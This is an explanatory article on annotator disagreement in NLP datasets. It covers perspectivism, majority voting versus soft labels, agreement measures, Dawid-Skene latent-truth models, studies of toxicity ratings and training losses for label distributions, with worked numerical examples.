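# Annotator disagreement as signal: perspectivist NLP, jury learning and preference-trained language models

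## What is lost when many people's labels become one?

Annotator disagreement occurs when several people label the same item in a dataset and give different answers. Developers of machine-learning models have usually kept one answer per item, most often the most common one. Since about the mid-2010s, a growing number of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of computing that deals with human language, have objected that the discarded answers can carry information, and they have built models that learn from all the answers. Their position is called perspectivism. A related method, jury learning, lets a developer choose whose predicted judgements decide a case. The argument also applies to chatbots, because developers train them on human judgements of which reply is better, and people sometimes disagree about that too.

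### From several judgements to one label

In supervised learning, a developer gives a model many items and the answers people chose for them, and the model learns to predict answers for new items. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, lists what is needed to produce these examples: a set of items such as sentences or posts, a phenomenon to look for (with written guidelines), a scheme that fixes the permitted answers, and a group of annotators, the people who do the labelling. Other authors call them raters, labelers or coders. Some annotators are experts, though Basile remarks that the "experts" are often the researchers, their students or their friends. Others are crowdworkers hired through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd labels are affordable in bulk but patchy, because each worker sees only some of the items and the developer has little control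 over who the workers are.

Developers pay for several labels per item mainly because they do not trust any single one. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that spam and carelessness are common in crowd work, and agreement between annotators serves as a check on quality. Developers may also want several labels because they recognise that people can classify the same thing differently without anyone being wrong, a motive described by Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Extra labels can be discarded after the quality check if they were collected only to guard against error, but not if they were collected to sample opinion, because then they are the data.

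Most projects merge their annotators' labels into one label per item, usually by majority vote. They treat the answer that most annotators chose as the true one, and use the resulting "gold standard" to both train and test models. Some teams instead discuss the disputed items until they settle on an answer, or bring in another annotator. Cabitza and colleagues call voting the fastest, cheapest and most common option.

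Suppose five annotators judge whether three online comments are toxic (1) or not (0).

| Comment | Ann. 1 | Ann. 2 | Ann. 3 | Ann. 4 | Ann. 5 | Majority label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

The majority labels put A and B in the same class, although everyone found A toxic and B's label would have flipped if one more person had sided with the minority. The soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose "toxic", preserves the margin of each vote. Annotators 4 and 5 were outvoted on two of the three comments, and the majority labels would have been the same without the six labels the developer paid them for.

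Cabitza and colleagues report a crowdsourced study of emotion recognition in which raters, on average, agreed with the majority less than half the time. In a radiology study, 13 experts diagnosed 427 images, and none of them sided with the majority in more than 89% of cases. The radiology result is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because experts who each made occasional, unrelated mistakes would also all depart from the majority now and then. The majority would then be right more often than any one expert, which is why people use voting. Voting does harm when the same people are repeatedly outvoted for the same reason, and in that case the make-up of the pool matters. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States are disproportionately white and young, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which aggregated labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators. Voting also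 gives everyone equal weight, including people who know little about the matter and people the model's decisions will never affect.

The majority label still has its uses. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts it for questions on which people largely agree, such as "Does this image contain a bird?", and contrasts these with questions such as "Is this comment toxic?" However, Fleisig and colleagues mention an image-labelling study in which annotators differed even over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

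### Measuring agreement

Before merging labels, dataset builders commonly measure how far the annotators agree. A plain percentage misleads, because some agreement comes about by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of a dataset in which 95% of items belong to one class. Two people who label at random, at those rates, will agree on 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than guessing. Chance-corrected measures therefore ask how much of the agreement that chance leaves open the annotators actually reached:

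kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of annotators by counting pairs. In the table above, all ten possible pairs of annotators agree on comment A. On B, the three who said "toxic" make three agreeing pairs and the two who said "not toxic" make one, so four pairs in ten agree, and the same is true of C. The observed agreement is the mean of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, which is 0.60. Ten of the fifteen labels are "toxic" and five are not, so two labels drawn at those rates match with probability (10/15)² + (5/15)² = 0.556, which is the expected agreement. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556) = 0.10. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that corrects for small samples, is 0.16.

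Either number looks very poor. Computational linguists adopted a rule of thumb from content analysis that a value above 0.8 indicates good reliability and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. On the more lenient scale many medical researchers use, 0.10 is "slight" agreement. A project manager who saw this score would probably rewrite the guidelines or look for better annotators.

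Yet annotators 1, 2 and 3 gave identical answers throughout, and so did 4 and 5. Within each group kappa is 1. Pair one person from the first group with one from the second and they agree on a single comment of three, which is below chance, with a kappa of −0.5. The low overall score comes entirely from a consistent difference between two groups, with no carelessness in it at all. Fleiss' formula has no place for this, since it uses only the number of annotators who chose each label and, as Artstein and Poesio point out, ignores which annotators they were. Suppose annotators 1 and 4, instead of 4 and 5, had called comment C toxic. The majority labels, the soft labels and the kappa of 0.10 would all stay as they are, but the two groups would be gone. (Three comments could never establish that real annotators fall into camps. For that the pattern would have to hold over many shared items.)

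Such patterns also matter for training. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which agreement scores were a poor predictor of how well a model would learn from a dataset. Models could learn from very noisy labels if the noise had no pattern, but learned poorly from labels with high agreement when the remaining disagreements had one. Artstein and Poesio still support agreement measures because, in their view, these are meant to test whether the guidelines capture something real, which a model's success in learning the labels does not show.

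Basile objects that a single score mixes how hard a task is with how much it depends on who is judging. To separate the two, Basile simulated ten annotators, split evenly into two backgrounds, who labelled 1,000 items. One setting controlled how often annotators made mistakes, and another controlled how often the right answer depended on an annotator's background. With majority labels, a classifier's accuracy fell as mistakes became more frequent, but this relationship weakened as more items depended on background. It became much clearer when Basile trained and tested a separate classifier for each annotator and averaged the ten accuracies. Because Basile built the two groups into the data, the experiment shows that merging labels can blur an evaluation, but not how often it does. The even split probably also exaggerates the effect, because when two equal groups disagree on an item, stray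 errors or a tie-break decide the majority label.

### Perspectivism

Perspectivism is the position that developers should keep differing annotator judgements and model them in both training and evaluation. Basile argued for this in 2020, before it had a name. He wrote that on a highly subjective task, such as judging offensive language, all the annotators' opinions are correct, and he called on researchers to publish every annotation along with a dataset. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues proposed the name "data perspectivism" in September 2021, in the first version of a paper that Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published under the same title in 2023. Surveys therefore credit different versions, with Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) citing the 2021 one in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* and Xu and Jurgens (2026) citing the 2023 one in *Beyond Consensus*.

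Both versions of the paper describe a weak and a strong perspectivism. A weak perspectivist gathers many judgements but may still reduce them to a single majority label, while a strong perspectivist keeps them all when training or testing the model. Plank introduced the term "human label variation", which others have adopted, for differences between annotators that reflect plausible readings rather than slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid.

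Keeping the labels still leaves open what a model should predict. It can predict the spread of answers, so that its target for comment B is the soft label of 0.6 instead of 1. Or it can predict each person's label, and learn that annotator 3 will call comment B toxic and annotator 4 will not. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, ran a competition with a separate task for each approach, using the same datasets. In one dataset, four annotators scored how closely two questions paraphrase each other, on a scale from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average is 1.25, a near-neutral score that none of them gave. In the first task, a system had to assign a quarter of the probability to each of the four scores, while in the second it had to predict which annotator gave each score.

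A developer can add up predictions for individuals to obtain a spread, as at least two of the competing teams did, but cannot recover individual predictions from a spread. Soft labels of 0.6 and 0.4 do not show whether the people who found comment B harmless are the same ones who found C toxic. Modelling individuals requires more from the dataset, which must record who gave each label and include enough labels from each annotator for a model to learn their habits. Jury learning depends on individual predictions because it must predict how each prospective juror would vote.

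### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text on web pages. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses people's judgements to make the models better at answering questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied a version of RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good responses, and the developers trained the model to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative responses from the model for about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with a judgement of which is better. The developers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for responses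 that the contractors would be likely to prefer. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the Bradley-Terry model is the formula usually used to relate these numbers to the judgements. It calculates the chance that one response is preferred to another from the difference between their scores.

In the last step, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them in place of human annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference pairs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement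 Learning from Human Feedback*, groups them with RLHF as preference fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large. The labels often record even less than that group's range of views. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that in the major public preference datasets, either one annotator judged each example or the developers merged several judgements into a consensus. Where only one annotator judged an example, there are no dissenting labels to recover.

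## When is disagreement information and when is it error?

A developer who keeps every annotator's label also keeps their misreadings and slips. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. A sentence may be ambiguous or lack context, the guidelines may be vague, and annotators differ in their beliefs and backgrounds but also in how much care they take. These sources can combine, as when people from different backgrounds resolve the same ambiguity in different ways. Some of the variation follows a pattern that a model could learn, and some is random. The classic statistical method for merging labels, some forty years older than perspectivism, treats all disagreement as annotator error.

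### The latent-truth model

Doctors who take the same patient's history may record different answers about whether the patient has had chest pain, although presumably only one answer is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each doctor's error rates without seeing the true answers. The method assumes that every item has one true label, which is hidden (or "latent"), and that annotators report it with varying accuracy.

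The model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for every possible true label, the chance that this annotator will choose each answer. A matrix can capture bias as well as sloppiness. One annotator may catch nearly all the toxic comments but also flag many harmless ones, while another does the reverse. If the matrices are known, along with how common each label is, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true label for an item:

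P(true label is c, given the answers) ∝ (share of items with label c) × (product, over annotators, of the chance that each would give their answer if c were true)

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which a model of annotation overrules the majority. Two annotators choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. But category 2 is four times as common, and the first two annotators mislabel 40% and 30% of category 2 items as category 1, while the third mislabels only 10% of category 1 items as category 2. Multiplying each category's prevalence by the probabilities of the three labels gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for category 2. Category 2 therefore has a probability of 89%.

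In practice, nobody knows the matrices or the true labels at the start, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them in two alternating steps. One step uses the current estimate of the true labels to count how often each annotator gave each answer, which yields the matrices and the share of each label. The other uses those figures to recalculate the probability of each true label with the formula above. The algorithm repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian, 2018) starts with a majority vote and rounds every probability to 0 or 1 in each iteration. It ran up to eight times faster than the original algorithm with similar accuracy.

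The five annotators and three comments from the previous section show what this does to a consistent minority. The majority vote makes A and B toxic and C not toxic. Counting each annotator's answers against those labels gives:

| | Annotators 1, 2 and 3 | Annotators 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Said "toxic" when the estimated label was toxic | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Said "not toxic" when the estimated label was not toxic | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

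The algorithm now estimates that annotators 4 and 5 are right half the time on toxic comments and never on harmless ones. In the second step, the score for "toxic" on comment B is 2/3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6. The score for "not toxic" is zero, because annotators 1, 2 and 3 have never called a harmless comment toxic. The algorithm therefore stops with B toxic and C harmless, each with probability 1, although both votes were only three to two. Certainty on so little evidence is partly an artefact of the zeros, which Passonneau and Carpenter avoid by adding a small amount to every count. But even if we add a whole imaginary answer to every count, the probability is still 97% that B is toxic and 96% that C is harmless.

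The estimates do something odder to annotators 4 and 5 than ignore them. Because both are more likely to say "toxic" about a harmless comment than about a toxic one, their votes against the majority on B and C now count in the majority's favour. Only the head count put them in this position. If the algorithm started from the minority's answers instead, it would settle on those just as firmly and find annotators 1, 2 and 3 unreliable, although the labels would be only a quarter as probable under that solution. (A real project would need far more than three items per person to estimate the matrices.)

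None of this is a problem when the question has a correct answer. The manual for Stan, a statistical programming language, applies the same model to diagnostic tests, with the tests as raters and the presence or absence of a condition as the hidden label. If a test keeps missing the condition, those misses are errors and not a perspective to preserve. The model also handles spammers well. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if a worker gives the same mix of answers whatever the true label is, those answers cancel out of the formula.

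They used the model to label the senses of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers per item, at less than half the cost of trained annotators. For most items the model gave one sense a high probability, even for words on which the trained annotators had often disagreed. Those high probabilities depend on the assumption that each word in context has one right sense. As comments B and C show, the model can give a probability close to 1 to an answer on which people are split.

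Later versions relax some of the assumptions. Xu and Jurgens describe models that add a difficulty parameter for each item, and one from 2025, NUTMEG, that infers a separate true label for each demographic group. A model like NUTMEG could estimate that annotators 4 and 5 are perfectly reliable about their own group's views, provided the data included each annotator's group.

### Disagreement that persists

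Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, were among the first to argue that disagreement does not fade with more annotators, or more careful ones, as it should if it were only error around a true label. They asked crowdworkers which medical relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two highlighted terms. Over 30 sentences, the spread of answers changed when the number of workers per sentence rose from 10 to 20, but was much the same with 30. In other experiments it settled at about 15 workers and remained stable up to 50. Workers also disagreed more when a sentence expressed the relation less clearly. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, but workers split over one which mentioned that, with antibiotics in short supply, people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus.

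Medical experts disagreed too, agreeing with one another on only 30% of the sentences. Their overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 81% for the crowd. The experts tended to mark a relation they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express it.

Aroyo and Welty's examples support a weaker claim than their conclusion that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative. Workers disagreed over whether a sentence about gadolinium, a substance used in medical imaging, described a cause or a side effect. The annotation scheme defined a cause as something that always produces its effect and a side effect as something a drug may produce. The sentence did not make clear which was meant, and experts could not tell either. Developers should know about this disagreement, but it most likely arose because the labels did not fit the language, and merging the two categories would probably remove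 it.

Natural language inference is a harder test for perspectivism, because it looks like a matter of plain comprehension. Annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, false, or neither. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 500 sentence pairs from five datasets and showed each to 50 people, who marked on a slider how likely the second sentence was to be true. They removed workers whose ratings were out of line with everyone else's, which would, if anything, hide disagreement. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

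They reasoned that random error should scatter the ratings around a single peak. For each pair they held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. If the extra curves were only fitting noise, the second model would predict the held-back ratings less well than the first. It usually predicted them as well or better. In about 20% of pairs, there was a second group of raters with more than a fifth of the weight, but hardly ever a third group that large. The answer to one such pair depended on whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs, however, did show a consensus around one answer.

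Annotators may disagree because they fill in missing context differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by asking raters to compare single words, then sentences containing them, then a sentence with a whole paragraph. Disagreement rose with the amount of context, from a rating variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which would add random scatter, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this part of their study as exploratory.

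Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset called ChaosNLI by collecting 100 labels for each of 4,645 examples. About a third of the examples came from a related task, in which people choose the likelier explanation of an event. The rest came from two standard inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and were chosen because the original five annotators had split three to two. Nie and colleagues checked the quality of the work using examples with an undisputed answer, since they expected too much disagreement to use agreement as the test. On the SNLI and MNLI part, about 40% of workers failed an entrance test of five easy items. For those who passed, roughly one item in ten was a hidden check, and workers who got more than a quarter of the checks wrong lost access. Average accuracy on the checks settled at around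 92%.

Among examples with close original votes, collecting a hundred labels each changed the majority answer for 25% of those from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI. Two SNLI examples show how differently a three-to-two vote can turn out. In one, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the question is whether she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators said yes, but 93 of the hundred said it was impossible to tell. In the other, a person is gliding under a huge parachute, and the question is whether they are "falling to safety". The hundred annotators split 50 to 50 between "true" and "impossible to tell".

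The check items give a rough idea of how much disagreement carelessness alone would produce. Workers got about 8% of undisputed items wrong, so the seven dissenters in a hundred on the headphones are about what we would expect from carelessness, but the fifty in the other case are far more. With five labels, the soft label for "true" was 0.6 in both cases, so neither soft labels nor majority votes could tell them apart.

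Annotators could still disagree because each is unsure and picks an answer more or less at random. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) offers some evidence against this. Its annotators could choose more than one label, but in 83% of responses they chose only one. Most of the variation was therefore between people who each had a definite answer, and it appeared even on items that had been unanimous in MNLI.

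### Who disagrees about toxicity

For toxic language, researchers can also ask what the people on each side of a disagreement have in common. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021) had 641 people in the United States rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Five of the posts were prejudiced against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing but no slurs. The participants then filled in questionnaires about their attitudes. One measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, which Sap and colleagues call racist beliefs.

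People with higher scores for racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (r = −0.57). These scores account for about a third of the variance in people's average ratings. Ratings of racism also correlated with believing that hate speech does harm (r = +0.53) and with being conservative (r = −0.44). Race mattered less. Black participants rated the posts as slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated them.

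The links were weaker for the other posts. People with traditional values found swearing more offensive, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation between racist beliefs and ratings of racism was only 0.09 for posts in African American English. In a second study, closer to ordinary crowdsourcing, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. The associations for anti-Black posts were in the same direction, and conservative raters were more likely to call posts in African American English racist or offensive.

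The first study's design probably explains some of the size of its correlations, because averaging a rater's scores over five hand-picked posts of one type reduces the effect of occasional mistakes. But ratings that were mostly mistakes would not correlate with answers to a questionnaire about race. A latent-truth model would treat these differences between raters as differences in accuracy, and which side it labeled accurate would depend on who was in the pool.

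Still, not every rating is equally sound. An annotator who rates a racist post as harmless because they share its prejudice is disagreeing systematically, but a developer building a filter to protect the people such posts attack has good reason to give that rating less weight. The developer has to decide whose judgement should count, which can't be determined from the correlations or a confusion matrix. Developers also shouldn't assume that annotators' backgrounds matter in every task. According to Xu and Jurgens, demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreement in less socially charged tasks, such as natural language inference.

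### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Some researchers now reject the idea of a ground truth altogether. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on data annotation from 2020 to 2025, call it a "positivistic fallacy" that treats a vital signal as technical noise. But annotations do contain a fair amount of noise. Xu and Jurgens report that Abercrombie and colleagues (2025) found annotators giving inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

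Annotators with the same opinions can still disagree because they make random slips. Suppose each annotator slips independently on about 15% of yes-or-no questions. Someone asked the same question twice would then change their answer about a quarter of the time, and two people with identical opinions would disagree equally often. Only disagreement above that level is evidence that the people differ, and we can't work out the level from a dataset in which each annotator sees each item only once. This calculation is a simplification, since people may waver mostly on ambiguous items, where both of their answers are reasonable. They may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

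Fine-grained label schemes may inflate disagreement, because annotators who work under poor conditions apply them less consistently (Valette 2024, cited by Xu and Jurgens). If so, some of the disagreement that a perspectivist would model as perspective comes from fatigue and too many label options. A developer could test this by paying annotators for more time, or by offering fewer labels, and measuring how much disagreement remains.

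Some of these effects produce consistent labels rather than noise. Xu and Jurgens mention annotators who choose their labels strategically to maximise pay. A worker who always answers "not toxic" because it is quickest is consistent and easy to predict. Repeating the questions would not expose them, and a model trained on individual labels would learn the shortcut as if it were an opinion.

To identify low-quality workers, Aroyo and Welty set aside the least clear sentences, then looked for workers who regularly disagreed with both the crowd and every other individual worker. They report that their measures were more than 90% effective. Annotators 4 and 5 would pass this test because they agree with each other. Two workers who took the same shortcut would also pass, while a lone annotator from an unusual background might fail.

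### Asking for reasons

All these methods judge annotators by the pattern of their answers. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators for their reasons instead. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. They wrote 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, the same four annotators read all the explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

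A label counted as an error on an item if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation for it. In one item, the first sentence says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the text does not give a maximum, and all four accepted this explanation. One had marked the second sentence as true, but on reflection all four, including the annotator who wrote it, rejected the explanation, so "true" counted as an error. Another had marked the sentence as false because "the context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". Two colleagues found this explanation reasonable, but the annotator who wrote it no longer did, so "false" also counted as an error.

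Before the second round, the 500 items had an average of 1.76 different labels each, 878 in total. The annotators then withdrew 129 of these, about 15%, which left 1.50 per item. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. By the annotators' own account, some of the disagreement was error, but much of it was not. The split seems similar when people compare chatbot responses. Xu and colleagues report that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

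Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried keeping an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. This lowered the number of labels per item to 1.28 and raised alpha to 0.69. It would be a poor rule for toxicity because the majority would again decide. Letting annotators judge their own explanations protects minority views better, but someone may drop a sound reading after seeing three colleagues argue for another, and someone who has misunderstood a sentence may misunderstand it again a month later.

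The procedure also takes a lot of time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes per item across all annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested whether software could replace the second round by identifying which of their own labels annotators would reject. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, well ahead of the purpose-built error detectors, but not as well as people.

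### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

VariErr lets annotators decide what counts as a mistake. Röttger and colleagues (2022) instead have the task designer decide before annotation begins. In a prescriptive task, the designer sets a rule for annotators to apply. Two people who give different answers cannot both have applied it correctly, so disagreement is error. In a descriptive task, the designer asks annotators for their own views, so disagreement is part of the data.

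How to treat the same five labels therefore depends on what the annotators were asked. If the guidelines define a toxic comment as one that contains a word on a given list, and comment B contains such a word, then annotators 4 and 5 got it wrong, and a latent-truth model should give their labels less weight. If the question was "Do you find this comment toxic?", all five answered correctly. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for people's own perceptions and gave no definition of toxicity, whereas many earlier hate-speech datasets came with detailed definitions. A company that writes guidelines for the people who rate its chatbot is also setting them a prescriptive task.

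In practice, both kinds of task can produce both kinds of disagreement. Annotators in a descriptive task can still make mistakes, such as misclicks, when they report their opinions. In a task with set rules, the rules may not cover every case. Sap and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators who had been given a definition of hate speech still disagreed widely, perhaps because they applied it badly or because it did not cover the posts they were labelling.

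More detailed rules can also increase agreement while reducing accuracy. Aroyo and Welty describe 2002 guidelines for marking people's locations that required annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, if a sentence says that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital", annotators must mark her as being in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, although the natural reading is that she has left.

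The designers of natural language inference datasets did not choose between a descriptive and a prescriptive task. Under the working definition from 2006, one sentence follows from another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount how some researchers wanted to tighten this into precise rules, while others wanted to record the inferences that untrained people naturally make. The field gradually moved towards the second approach without formally settling the question. Its datasets ended up combining light instructions, which suit a descriptive task, with a single correct label per item, which suits a prescriptive one.

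## How does a model learn from the spread of labels?

A classifier that sorts comments into "toxic" and "not toxic" computes a score for each option, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To train it, a developer chooses a loss, a formula that measures how far the probabilities are from a target. An algorithm then adjusts the model in many small steps to reduce the average loss over the training data. To train the model on the spread of labels, the developer can keep the model, algorithm and formula the same and change only the target, from the majority label to the soft label.

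### The loss and its minimum

The usual formula is cross-entropy:

loss = − Σ (target share of each option) × log(predicted probability of that option)

For a yes-or-no question, let s be the share of annotators who said "toxic" and q the probability the model gives to "toxic". The formula becomes:

loss = − s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction q is −s/q + (1 − s)/(1 − q). It is negative when q is below the share s, zero when they are equal and positive when q is above s, so the loss is smallest when q = s. With more than two options, cross-entropy is the entropy of the shares plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the shares and the prediction. The model cannot change the entropy, and the divergence is zero if the prediction matches the shares and positive otherwise.

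For comment B from the first section, which three of five annotators called toxic, the two targets give these losses (with natural logarithms, as in all the calculations below):

| Predicted probability of "toxic" | Loss with majority label (s = 1) | Loss with soft label (s = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches certainty, but with the soft label it rises once the prediction passes 0.6.

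A real model cannot set its prediction for each comment independently, because the same parameters serve all of them. If it cannot tell a large group of similar comments apart, it will learn their average target. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call each comment in such a group toxic. Soft labels will average 0.6 however many annotators label each comment. But the majority label will be "toxic" for 68% of the comments with five annotators each, and for 85% with 25. A model trained on majority labels would become more confident with more annotators per comment, even though people would disagree about the comments just as much.

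### Training on every label

A developer can also skip the shares and treat every label as a separate training example, without recording who gave it. Comment B then appears five times, three times as "toxic" and twice as "not toxic", with a total loss of:

− 3 log q − 2 log(1 − q) = 5 × [− 0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)]

This is five times the soft-label loss, so the minimum is still at 0.6. If every item has five labels, the loss for the whole dataset is also five times as large, so the two methods have the same optimum.

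When a model trains on every label, items with more labels count for more. *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of about 14,000 words from tweets, labelled by part of speech. Most words have five labels, but 946 have many more, probably because they were part of a tutorial that every annotator completed. The average is 16.4 labels per word, so about 7% of the words account for roughly 70% of the labels. A model trained on all the labels would learn mostly from those 946 words. Dividing each item's loss by its number of labels removes this imbalance.

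### Soft labels are estimates

Five annotators are a small sample of the people who could have judged a comment. The standard error of a share s from n independent annotators is √(s(1 − s)/n). When s is 0.6, that is about 0.22 with five annotators, 0.07 with 50 and 0.05 with 100. If 60% of those people would call the comment toxic, a majority of five annotators would still label it "not toxic" 32% of the time.

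Soft labels can be useful for training even when each one is unreliable. Sampling errors go in both directions, so a model can average them out by learning from many similar comments. But a large network may memorise the soft label of each training comment, errors included, so a developer would need to check its predictions on comments it has not seen.

### Early experiments

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) tested soft labels on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny pictures that each show one of ten things, such as a cat, a deer or a truck. Crowdworkers gave 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, so the standard error of any label's share is at most about 0.07. Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of neural network on the official labels and again on the soft labels, then tested them on other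 images.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a deliberately harder set, in which "deer" included ibexes and gazelles, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy against the correct labels improved by more, falling from 0.7 to 0.5 on the ordinary images and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the harder ones, largely because the networks became much less confident in their wrong predictions and only slightly less confident in their correct ones.

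Any target that discourages certainty might have had this effect. To find out, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on 50,000 images with official labels and continued their training with various targets. For one network, VGG, these were the results on images it had not seen:

| Target in further training | Cross-entropy against human shares |
|---|---|
| Official labels | 0.54 |
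| Artificial blends of two images and their labels | 0.47 |
| Average human shares for the image's category | 0.42 |
| Human shares for the image itself | 0.34 |
| One label drawn at random from those shares each time | 0.35 |

Softer targets helped in general, but each image's own label shares helped most. Training on single labels drawn at random from those shares worked about as well as training on the shares directly, as the algebra above suggests. But the networks did not get better at predicting the official labels. VGG's cross-entropy against those labels was 0.21 after training on human shares and 0.20 after training on official labels.

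The evidence for the robustness claimed in the paper's title is mixed. Peterson and colleagues attacked the networks by changing the pixels slightly to increase the error. Under a simple attack, soft labels raised accuracy for five of the eight networks, in one case from 24% to 35%, and lowered it for two. Cross-entropy fell by about half, but it also falls when a network makes just as many errors with less confidence. Under a stronger attack, accuracy was 1% with soft labels and 0% without.

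These results also do not depend on a perspectivist view of disagreement. Uma and colleagues point out that people disagreed about the CIFAR images mostly because the images were hard to make out, and that each image still shows only one kind of object. Calling a blurry cat a dog is a mistake, but it helps a network learn which images look alike.

In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) kept the official label as a target and added the distribution of annotators' answers as a second. Their network has one output for each target, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. They tried three losses for the distribution: cross-entropy, KL divergence, and a reversed KL divergence that favours narrower predictions. Their two tasks were labelling words in tweets by part of speech and deciding whether a proposed stem belonged to a word.

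In cross-validation on the tweets, accuracy rose from 85.7% to between 86.6% and 86.8%, depending on the loss. On a separate test set, it rose from 85.8% to between 85.9% and 86.3%. For stems, accuracy rose from 73.6% to between 75.3% and 77.1%. But the F1 score for stems, which balances missed cases against false alarms, improved only with the reversed KL divergence, from 57.6 to 58.4, and fell to about 56 with the other two losses.

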